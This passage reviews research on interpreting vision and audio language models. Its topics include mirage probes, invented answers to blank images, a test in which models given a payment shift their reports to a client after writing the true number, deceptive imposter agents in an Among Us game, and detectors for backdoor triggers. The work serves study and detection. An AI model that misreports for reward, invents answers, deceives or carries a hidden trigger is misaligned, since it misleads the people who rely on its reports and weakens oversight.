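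*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activations reveal a mirage when the image is present. Nobody can observe such a mirage directly, so the researchers ran each question with and without its image and inferred a label from the two replies. They labelled the reply with the image mirage-like if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. They left out cases where the model invented a different answer without the image.

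Suppose a model is asked whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and it answers "No, the lungs are clear" both with and without the X-ray. That answer is labeled mirage-like, even though the model may have examined the X-ray and reached the answer it would have guessed anyway. The label shows only that the model didn't need the image to give that answer, not that it ignored the image.

To stop probes from relying on the topic of a question, the researchers built contrastive pairs. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question four times without changing its meaning. If some versions produced a mirage-like reply and others a non-mirage one, the researchers paired one of each. Each pair has the same image and almost the same question. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on these pairs from three benchmarks, two of them medical. Guessing would give 50%.

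| Classifier | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the reply only | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| Linear probe on the residual stream | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Linear probe on differences in the residual stream | 91.8% | 77.4% |

The ordinary probe beat the text classifier by 7 to 9 points, so the activations seem to contain some information that the wording doesn't. The pairs were important for this result, since on a larger dataset without them, the text classifier beat the linear probe on both models (75.7% against 71.4%, and 72.8% against 59.0%).

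The much higher scores in the last row come from matched runs of the same question:

Δh = h(with image) − h(without image)

Someone monitoring a model in use would normally have only the first activation. They could run the model again without the image, but then they could just compare the two replies, which is how the researchers made the labels. The high accuracy may therefore be partly circular. For example, if the second run includes the model's reply without the image, the difference between the activations will tend to be small when the replies are alike and large when one of them is a refusal. The relevant figures for monitoring a single run are 72.2% and 61.2%, which are too low for a useful alarm.

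Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from the text alone, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there. To measure how much the text helps, they compute

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

without showing the image. If the question raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.33, PHI is about 1.2. For Ovis, this was the average on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, while on VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about medical scans, the average was −0.41. The text of the VQA-RAD questions didn't help, yet the model still produced mirages, and probes recognised these more accurately than those on the other benchmarks.

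An invented internal image could explain this, but so could a tendency to answer "no" to medical questions. The researchers present the two causes as a hypothesis and haven't tested it by changing activations. A direct test could check whether visual features for invented content, such as "clear lungs", become active when there is no X-ray.

### Registering a black image and answering anyway

In *To See or To Please* (first released in March 2026 and later corrected), Hong and Quan replaced photographs with black images of the same size. They asked each of nine VLMs 1,000 questions and applied three measures to every case.

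1. **Does the model register that the picture is missing?** The researchers take sentences such as "The image is completely black" and calculate how much more likely the model is to produce them when the image is black:

   LAD = highest value, over all the sentences, of S(sentence | black image) − S(sentence | photograph)

S is the average log probability per token. The model passes if LAD exceeds 1.5, which means the typical probability of a token has risen about 4.5-fold.

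2. **Does its output depend on the picture?** The researchers compare the probabilities of the next token with the photograph (p) and with the black image (q):

   VNS = Σ p · log(p / q)

They average this over the 30% of positions where it is largest and use a threshold of 1. If there are only two possible tokens and the probability of one falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the value is about 1.15.

3. **Does it answer or refuse?** A language model judges whether the reply gives a definite answer or acknowledges the problem.

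The table shows the share of cases in each category for six of the models and for all nine together.

| Model | Black image not registered | Registered, but output changes little | Registered, output changes, model invents an answer | Registered, output changes, model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 5.3% | 14.8% | 71.8% | 8.1% |
| Molmo2-4B | 42.8% | 25.2% | 31.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.1% | 27.5% | 25.5% | 46.9% |
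| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.0% | 4.7% | 40.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 98.0% |
| All nine | 5.6% | 18.6% | 28.1% | 47.8% |

Hong and Quan call the invented answers "visual sycophancy". Two people checked a sample of 25, and 20 of the answers gave no sign in the text that the image was black. The overall figure of 28.1% depends on the thresholds, and raising the VNS threshold from 0.5 to 2 lowers it from 35.8% to 14.7%.

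The behaviour isn't inevitable in VLMs, since it almost disappeared in Qwen3-VL. In two other families, the larger version invented answers more often than the smaller one (72B compared with 7B for Qwen2.5-VL, and 90B compared with 11B for Llama 3.2 Vision). Hong and Quan suspect that Qwen3-VL's later training made the difference, but they can't separate this from other changes between the generations. The improvement may also be specific to black images, because Ben-Levi and colleagues found mirages in Qwen3-VL-32B when they removed the image entirely, although they also asked different questions.

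Earlier versions of the study reported 75.9% instead of 28.1%. They counted a case as sycophancy if the model's own reply was more probable than a fixed refusal sentence. A model's own reply is almost always more probable than a sentence someone else wrote, even when the reply is a refusal, so the rule counted 4,299 refusals as invented answers.

The error may also explain why an attempt to fix the problem failed. Hong and Quan had trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its replies to real photographs over its replies to black images, using cases selected by the old rule. Invented answers to black images rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. Many of the rejected replies were probably refusals, so the training may have taught the model not to refuse.

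The measures above use the model's output probabilities. Hong and Quan also trained probes on activations, which distinguished black images from photographs with at least 99% accuracy in every model. Even Molmo2, which had failed the first measure in 42.8% of cases, reached this accuracy, so failing that measure doesn't mean that the model can't detect the change. The two kinds of image are easy to tell apart, because a black image differs from a photograph in almost every respect. The probes don't show that the model represents its own answer as unfounded or uses the signal at all, and Hong and Quan make neither claim.

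### Is an invented answer deception?

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey by a different Chen team from those in earlier sections, defines deception without requiring intent. A signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that differs from the sender's, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. A hallucination differs in that the sender gains nothing from the receiver's response.

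Describing a black image as a busy street could mislead a user, but in the blank-image experiment no user acts on the answer, and the model has nothing to gain from it. The experiment doesn't test whether the model benefited during training because human raters rewarded confident answers. It also doesn't establish what the model "believes" about the street. The results therefore fit the second cause best, in that the model registers that the picture is missing but fails to act on that information.

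Hong and Quan use "sycophancy" in a narrow sense, since no user in their experiment applies pressure. They suggest "visual akrasia", acting against one's own better evidence, as an equally good name. Researchers could test whether the model is acting strategically by telling it in some runs that the user can see the image too. If it invented fewer answers in those runs, this would suggest that its behaviour depends on whether the user could notice.

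### Agreeing with a wrong report

A model can also fail to contradict a text it has reason to doubt. In *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) gave four VLMs a chest X-ray with a written report and asked whether the image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. When the report was wrong, such as a normal report paired with an abnormal X-ray, none of the models answered "contradicts".

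If a model had found the contradiction and was concealing it, a probe should distinguish matching reports from wrong ones, and the model should answer "contradicts" when steered along the mismatch direction or when the option "inconclusive" is removed. The probes had AUROCs of only 0.64–0.65. When InternVL2-8B was steered, "contradicts" stayed at 0% at every strength, while "inconclusive" rose from 8.5% to 16.9%. With "inconclusive" removed, the same model answered "contradicts" for at most 3.0% of the wrong reports, compared with 1.3% of the correct ones.

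The researchers conclude that the models are uncertain and aren't concealing anything. The results count against concealment, but a failure to detect the disease would explain them about as well as uncertainty. InternVL2 rarely gave an uncertain answer, and it labelled 97.3% of the abnormal X-rays as supporting a normal report. Steering along a direction derived from such a weak signal might also fail even if the model had a clearer signal elsewhere. The experiment needs X-rays on which the model has been shown to recognise the disease, and a case in which steering does produce "contradicts".

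*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) covers user pressure more directly than this experiment, in which no user expresses an opinion. It checks whether a model's written reasoning describes the image differently after the user suggests an answer, whereas earlier tests of VLMs looked only at the final answer. However, written reasoning is also output, so a changed description doesn't show whether the activations still contain the model's original reading of the image.

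### Paid to misreport

*Read, Then Shade?* (Hasani Balyani, November 2026) tested misreporting with an explicit incentive. A red circle sits above a number between 0 and 20, and the model must report the number to a client who can't see the scene and will move to the position it reports. The prompt promises the model a simulated payment that is highest if the client ends up three units to one side of the circle. The model receives the scene as an image, as a sentence giving the true number, or as both. The table shows how many of 120 reports were exactly three units off in the paid direction.

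| Model | Number read correctly when asked neutrally | Text | Both | Image | Image, plain instruction to add or subtract three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 100% | 120 | 120 | 87 | 120 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 100% | 120 | 120 | 115 | 120 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63% | 19 | 21 | 6 | 19 |
| InternVL3 2B | 68% | 120 | 120 | 28 | 44 |

All four models followed the payment less often when they had to read the number from the image, though the difference for Qwen2.5-VL 7B was not statistically significant. Gemma and InternVL3 often misread the scene, so their results mix poor perception with misreporting. Qwen2.5-VL 3B read every scene correctly. Of its 33 image reports that didn't follow the payment, 20 gave the true number and 13 were wrong in some other way, so they don't show that pictures make it honest.

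The order of the output also mattered. When Qwen2.5-VL 3B had to write down its reading before its report, it read all 120 images correctly and then shifted 117 of the reports. The transcript alone rules out a failure of perception in those 117 cases, because the model wrote the right number and then gave the client a different one. Three of the four models still shifted all 120 reports when they received the number as text, even after being told that the client wanted the true position.

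It is less clear that the models were pursuing the payment. The prompt names the rewarded position so precisely that the models may have treated it as an instruction. The number of shifted text reports from Qwen2.5-VL 3B also depended heavily on the wording, ranging from 7 to 120 across five versions of the payment sentence.

Hasani Balyani examined no activations and makes no claims about intent. But the design would suit a test of internal detectors, because the true number is known and the plain instruction produces the same shifted report without a payment. A probe that responded equally with and without the payment would probably be detecting the shift or obedience, a weakness that some text probes in the previous section also had.

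### No deception probes for pictures or speech

No published study seems to have tested a deception probe on image or speech input. Qwen3-VL-8B is a vision-language model, but researchers tested its probe, described in the previous section, on text. In audio and video research, "deception detection" often means judging whether people are lying, as models do in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025).

Existing work on deceptive VLMs relies on their behaviour. *Debate with Images* (ICML 2026) includes a benchmark of situations in which a model may mislead a user about an image it has understood, for instance by hiding an important detail. To detect this, several AI agents debate the answer and must support their claims with evidence from the image. With GPT-4o, accuracy was 1.25 times that of existing methods. This approach doesn't need access to a model's activations, but without them it can't directly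 confirm that the model registered the detail it left out.

In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had VLM agents play a version of Among Us in a 3D world. Two of the eight players are secret "imposters", who must eliminate the others without being found out. The researchers identified 23 kinds of deceptive act, many of them nonverbal, such as pretending to work on a task or fleeing after a kill. The imposters' motives are clearer than in most experiments because the game gives them an explicit aim and they write a private note on the purpose of many of their actions.

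The study provides less evidence about deception based on sight. When the imposters had only a first-person view, they made no kills in ten games, so Ahn and colleagues gave all players a full map in the main experiments. The researchers cite earlier work that detected deception from activations in text-only games, but they didn't try this in the 3D version.

A detector trained on text might work on some of these cases, but researchers might have to correct it for the shift that images cause, as with the refusal direction. For speech, researchers would also need statements that are false because of how something sounds, such as a report that an angry caller was calm. If the transcript alone contradicted the model's report, a detector could succeed without using information about the sound.

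### Hidden triggers in vision-language models

Research on backdoors has gone further than research on deception probes. In a VLM, the trigger can be a word, a phrase or part of an image. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) found that trigger words in text models draw attention away from other words, and used this to build a detector. For VLMs, the dissertation presents new attacks instead of a detector.

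*EntropyScan* (2026) applies a related idea to images. It looks for backdoored models by measuring how a model spreads its attention over the visual tokens. The total attention to an image varies, so the method first rescales it:

share of token j = attention to token j / attention to all visual tokens

If an image has two tokens that receive 6% and 2% of the model's attention, their shares of the image's attention are 75% and 25%. The method then calculates the entropy of these shares, which is low when a few tokens receive most of the attention, and compares it layer by layer with the entropy in clean models. Unusual entropy suggests that someone has tampered with the model, but it doesn't show what the trigger does.

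*HalluProbe* (2026) is a test for backdoors that needs only the model's output. Training a backdoor into a model can make it more likely to mention the attacker's target even when the trigger is absent. The method therefore provokes hallucinations and counts the hallucinated words. If one word is far more common than the next most common, the model may have a backdoor. A model without a backdoor could also hallucinate one particular object often, so the choice of threshold matters.

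A third method monitors individual inputs. The detector in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) compares a model's activations with its normal behaviour on clean inputs. In a search task with BLIP, it caught 92.4% of the triggered cases and raised false alarms on 9.9% of the clean ones. At these rates, if one input in 1,000 contained a trigger, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct. In a test with Qwen3-VL, where the trigger made the model refuse requests, it caught all 500 triggered cases with a false alarm rate of 2.6%. An alarm can also help investigators find the part of the input that caused it. The trigger in these experiments appears to be a word in the text, so the results don't show whether the method would catch one hidden in a picture.

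## What would an interpretability toolkit for all modalities need?

Suppose a company uses a voice assistant to summarise complaint calls, and the assistant reports that a shouting customer was calm. To find out why, an investigator would need to save the assistant's activations, change some of them, identify those that correspond to the shouting, and prepare a second recording that differs only in tone of voice. They would then break the activations into features and work out what each feature represents. They would also need to test the procedure on cases with a known cause to check whether its results are reliable.

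Software exists for several of these tasks, but much of it works only on text or only on images.

### Recording and changing activations

Researchers build most open models with PyTorch, a programming library. PyTorch lets them attach a hook, a short piece of code, to any part of a model. The hook runs whenever that part produces an output, called its activations, and can save or replace them. Probing requires only saving activations, while activation patching and steering also require replacing them.

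*TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) describes a library that works with any PyTorch model, including models that take several inputs or consist of separate networks. This suits an omni model, which has encoders, a Thinker and a Talker. The user specifies which activations to save and which to overwrite, runs the model and reads the results. The library also includes more than 25 ready-made methods.

Older libraries meet some of these needs. According to Poupart, Captum has more than 35 ready-made methods, mostly for finding which inputs influenced an output, but can't change activations. nnsight can change activations in any PyTorch model but has no ready-made methods, and TransformerLens works only on transformers. Poupart chose the points of comparison to highlight TDHook's strengths, so the comparison isn't neutral. TDHook should also work on audio-language models built in PyTorch, but Poupart's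 demonstrations use images, text and reinforcement learning.

TransformerLens has one advantage over such general libraries, which is that it converts each model to a common format, so the same name refers to the same part in every model. With a general library, a researcher who moves an experiment from Qwen3-Omni to MiniCPM-o has to work out which parts correspond. A toolkit for all modalities would need a list of these correspondences.

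Prisma brings the approach of TransformerLens to vision. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report that it supports more than 75 image and video transformers, with tools for saving activations, switching parts off and finding circuits. The models include CLIP, so Prisma can help examine the encoder of a VLM such as LLaVA-1.5, but the projector and the language model would still need other tools.

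### Finding the place or the moment

A saved activation has a position in a sequence, and the investigator needs to know which part of the picture or recording it stands for. LLaVA-1.5 has 24 rows of 24 visual tokens, each for a patch 14 pixels wide. Counting from zero, visual token n is at

row = n / 24, rounded down; column = the remainder

If an image model divides its input into rows of 24 patches, each 14 pixels square, and numbers tokens, rows and columns from zero, token 300 is in row 12 and column 12. Its patch starts 168 pixels from the top and 168 from the left. In Qwen3-Omni, audio token n covers the time from 80n to 80(n + 1) milliseconds, so token 40 starts 3.2 seconds into the recording. Other models divide their inputs differently, so a toolkit needs a separate conversion from token number to input position for each.

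A token may also carry information from elsewhere in the input. Joseph (2024) explains in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, the forum post that introduced Prisma, that patches in a typical image encoder can exchange information in both directions, unlike tokens in a language model. This makes it harder to tell where information in an image encoder came from. In the experiments by Kravets and colleagues, for example, the CLIP token that most strongly activated an object's feature usually lay outside the object. To check how far information spreads, an investigator could alter one patch, or one moment of a recording, and measure how much the other tokens change.

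Such checks require labels for the parts of an input. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, gives each picture a single label, so a photo of a man eating a burrito is labeled only "burrito". One of Prisma's contributors also labeled the man, his shirt and the cutlery, using a program that outlines objects. The equivalent labels for a recording would give the start and end times of each word, voice and background noise.

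### Changing one property at a time

In the talk *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman attributes the shortage of work on multimodal models to a lack of effective methods for corrupting images. NOTICE addressed this problem by using pairs of real images. For sound, the waveform-swap control can show that the recording matters, but not whether the words, the voice or the background noise made the difference.

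To test for anger, an investigator needs two recordings with the same speaker and words but a different tone. Peng and Nuchged used such pairs. Patching works best if the recordings are also the same length. If the calm version takes 4 seconds and the shouted one 3.2, Qwen3-Omni turns them into 50 and 40 audio tokens, and the activations don't line up. Stretching the shorter recording would fix this but also slow the speech, and the model may use speed as a sign of anger. A speech synthesiser could produce both versions with the same timing, but people would have to confirm that only the tone had changed.

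### Features for every part of the model

Each SAE or transcoder is specific to one layer of one model. An omni model has an image encoder, an audio encoder, projectors, a language model and often a speech generator, so a complete set of SAEs or transcoders for it would be large.

Some parts of this toolkit already exist. Prisma includes more than 80 trained SAEs for vision models, and transcoders for CLIP. Aparin and colleagues trained SAEs on the speech encoders of Whisper and HuBERT, and two teams trained transcoders for the language model in Gemma-3-4b-it. Venhoff and colleagues found that text SAEs can also work on the later layers of some VLMs. But these tools are for different models, so an investigator can't combine them to trace a sound from a recording to an answer.

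Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, released software that trains cross-layer transcoders and builds attribution graphs from them. An ordinary transcoder uses features from one layer alone. If the concept "bus" persists through ten layers, it can therefore appear as ten separate features and clutter the graph. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to its own layer and to later ones:

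m̂(L) = b(L) + Σ W(l→L) · z(l), summed over all layers l up to L

Here m̂(L) approximates the MLP's output at layer L, z(l) contains the feature activations at layer l, W(l→L) contains the weights that carry them to layer L, and b(L) is a learned offset. A single "bus" feature can then replace the ten.

Cross-layer transcoders need a separate set of output weights from each layer to itself and every later layer. A model with 16 layers needs 136 sets, compared with 16 for ordinary transcoders, and a model with 48 layers needs 1,176.

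Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on Llama-3.2-1B, a small 16-layer text model, using 65,536 features per layer. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on a machine with eight H100 chips. Compression reduced the storage needed for the saved activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Their transcoders explained roughly 70–80% of the variance on this model and the older GPT-2.

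Their examples are all text. In other modalities, 300 million tokens is about 520,000 images for LLaVA-1.5 or 6,700 hours of audio for Qwen3-Omni. Public datasets of that size exist, so the size of current omni models is probably a greater obstacle than the amount of data.

Like the earlier graphs for Gemma, these graphs also keep attention patterns fixed, but this limitation is more serious for omni models. When a model describes a helicopter that isn't in the soundtrack, the graphs can't show why it attended to the picture, which is what an investigator most wants to know. Draye and colleagues plan to include attention in later versions.

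### Models that describe activations

Many features have no obvious name. Joseph gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which could represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". In one of Joseph's demonstrations, a classifier with 1,000 labels identified the centre of a green apple as a bagel. Sounds are at least as difficult to name. Label scores don't show whether the feature is unclear or the labeller misheard it.

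Another option is to train a model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for this purpose. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how they work:

1. The verbaliser, a copy of the model under study, receives an activation h in place of a word's vector and writes a few short fragments of English.
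2. The reconstructor, a copy with the later layers removed, reads the fragments and produces an activation ĥ.
3. Training changes both copies to bring ĥ closer to h.

Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If the reconstruction leaves an average squared error of 3 and always guessing h̄ leaves 10, the FVE is 0.7. NLAs for three Claude models reached about 0.6 to 0.8.

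This measure doesn't require the text to be readable or true. To keep it readable, Anthropic's researchers first trained the verbaliser on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, then penalised it for moving too far from that style.

Šekrst and Geld object that such a description can identify an activation without explaining it. For example, the description might be that the activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, removing the second part, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

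An experiment by Anthropic's researchers supports this. They removed individual claims about the input from the descriptions and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. It worsened most when they removed true claims, but removing false claims also worsened it more when those claims were related to the real topic than when they were unrelated. False claims therefore seem to improve the score more when they are close to the truth, although the trends were noisy. The rate of invented claims also stayed flat during training.

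NLAs can still suggest useful hypotheses. In one of Anthropic's tests, an auditing agent with an NLA found the root cause of a model's planted misbehaviour without access to its training data, which agents with SAEs had failed to do. In another, an NLA's description indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version and steered the model with the difference. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but point out that the evidence comes from the steering, not from the reconstruction score. They add that a model's real hidden goals are harder to check, because researchers know the right answer only when they have planted the goal.

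Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how much the descriptions help a reader. Each test combined a true account of a conversation with false versions that changed one or two details. A language model acted as the judge and ranked the accounts using either the conversation or the description of an activation. The result is the judge's gain:

gain = (score with real evidence − score with shuffled evidence) / (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence)

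If the judge scores 0.40 out of 1 with shuffled evidence and 0.55 with the real evidence, the gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The gain was 92–100% with the conversation itself, but with NLA descriptions it was only 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. Among other readouts, it was at most 7% with the logit lens and 19% with an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations.

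Anyone can answer these questions by reading the conversation, without an NLA. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, and established the ground truth by running the model without the hint. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. A probe may therefore be the better tool when an investigator already knows what to look for.

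Denamganaï also proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that people will understand the descriptions correctly. A verbaliser could write "calm" for every angry voice and "angry" for every calm one, and a reconstructor could reverse the swap. The score would be good, but the investigator would be wrong every time. In the experiments, such private codes didn't explain the poor results.

Both evaluations concern text. For sound, a verbaliser could write a phrase such as "a raised voice that shakes at the end", which no single vocabulary entry can express. But it would need suitable examples to start from. Summaries of transcripts would teach it to describe the words and ignore the voice, and captions of the sound could be too general, like the one that described the syllable "ba" as a man speaking. The FVE might not reveal the problem, because a description that omits the tone could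 still score well if the words account for most of the variance. A better test would be whether a judge could match descriptions to recordings of the same words spoken in different tones.

### Cases with known answers

Artificial inputs are the easiest source of known answers. Rudman describes a test in which VLMs count the sides of abstract shapes. Current models scored close to zero, and their encoders gave geometrically different shapes similar internal representations. This suggests that the information about shape is already unclear when it reaches the language model. Small models also help, because researchers can examine them more fully. The first release of Prisma included nine tiny vision transformers, some with only one layer.

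To test an audit, researchers would need models with a known reason for misreporting. They could train one copy of a voice assistant to ignore tone of voice, another to agree with the manager, and a third to hide complaints for a reward, then check whether the audit identifies the right cause in each copy. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, since deliberate training may leave clearer traces than a problem that arises by accident.

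### Auditing a voice assistant

An audit of the assistant that called a shouting customer calm could go as follows:

| Task | Tool | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the error | People rate the caller's tone without knowing the assistant's report | Calm calls, in case the assistant describes everyone as calm |
| Find the relevant activations | Conversion of the times of the shouting into audio tokens | Tokens from quieter parts of the call |
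| Test whether the model registers anger | Linear probes on the encoder and language model, using activations saved with TDHook | Recordings with the same speaker and words but a different tone |
| Test whether anger affects the report | Activation patching from an angry recording into a calm one | Patches from another calm recording, and patches at random positions |
| Test the influence of the manager and of incentives | Prompts in which the manager expects calm callers, or the assistant earns a reward for reporting few complaints | An irrelevant instruction, and a plain instruction to write "calm" |
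| Look for unexpected causes | SAE features and NLA descriptions | Descriptions from unrelated calls, and steering to test each candidate |
| Test the audit itself | The same procedure on assistants with planted causes | An assistant without a planted cause |

Suppose the probes recover the anger, and patching it into calm recordings changes 80% of the reports under neutral instructions. If the figure falls to 10% when the manager expects calm callers, poor perception is an unlikely cause, and the assistant is probably adjusting its report to the manager's opinion. If the figure falls only when the assistant earns a reward for reporting few complaints, an incentive becomes a more plausible cause. The plain instruction matters here because the assistant may treat the mention of a reward as an order to write "calm".

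If patching has little effect even under neutral instructions, the model may represent the anger without using it. But the patch may also have missed some relevant positions, so the investigator should repeat it at all the audio tokens before concluding this. The investigator should also compare the assistant's written and spoken answers, because if the model has a separate Talker, the Talker could introduce the error.

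An investigator with access to the model's weights could do most of this with existing methods. The last two tasks are more demanding because they require an SAE and an NLA that fit this assistant, as well as copies of the assistant with planted causes.

### Is it too early to leave text?

Researchers disagree about how much priority this work deserves. In the March 2024 forum post, Joseph argued that interpretability research on images and other modalities is crucial for safety, because advanced AI will handle more than text. One commenter called such work a reasonable way to diversify research but objected to "crucial", arguing that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's internal computation in detail, had not yet done anything useful in any domain. The commenter compared this to fusion power. Many countries will eventually need fusion plants, but it makes little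 sense to worry about building them abroad before anyone has built one that works.

Joseph mostly agreed, and said the objection might change how the project was presented. Another commenter replied that the purpose of interpretability is to understand models, and said interpretability research had already explained how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Others doubted that it had. The sceptics wanted evidence that the methods could do something specific better than existing ones, at least in a test bed.

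Another commenter argued that some general lessons may be easier to learn from image models. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are small compared with language models of similar ability. Some image models also have known correct outputs, whereas nobody knows the ideal probability a language model should assign to each possible next word. For example, an autoencoder should return the picture it received, and researchers can check a network that has learned a 3D scene against the original scene.

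The same commenter suspected that language makes researchers overconfident. They tend to look for concepts that already have names, and may overlook useful ones that don't. In pictures, people notice a lot of structure they can't name, so researchers would have to develop methods for unfamiliar concepts. Joseph went further and suggested that language may be the special case, because people have already divided the world into words. A model that learns from images alone, or from sensors that people lack, might divide it differently.

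Experiments since then have shown that other modalities add their own obstacles. Steering with a refusal direction from text made Molmo2 refuse nearly every safe image until D'Incà and colleagues corrected for the shift that images cause. The argument about small models is less convincing for VLMs and omni models, which contain a full language model and can give many acceptable answers to a question. It applies better to their encoders, which researchers can test on artificial images and sounds.

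When a commenter asked about a single framework for every modality, Joseph called it the "north star" but wanted to concentrate on vision before audio. To satisfy sceptics, such a framework would also have to produce useful results. For the voice assistant, it would have to help investigators identify planted causes more often than they could by only questioning the assistant. That may be difficult, because in the hidden-goal experiments by Hollinsworth and colleagues, asking text models whether they had answered truthfully worked about as well as probing their activations.
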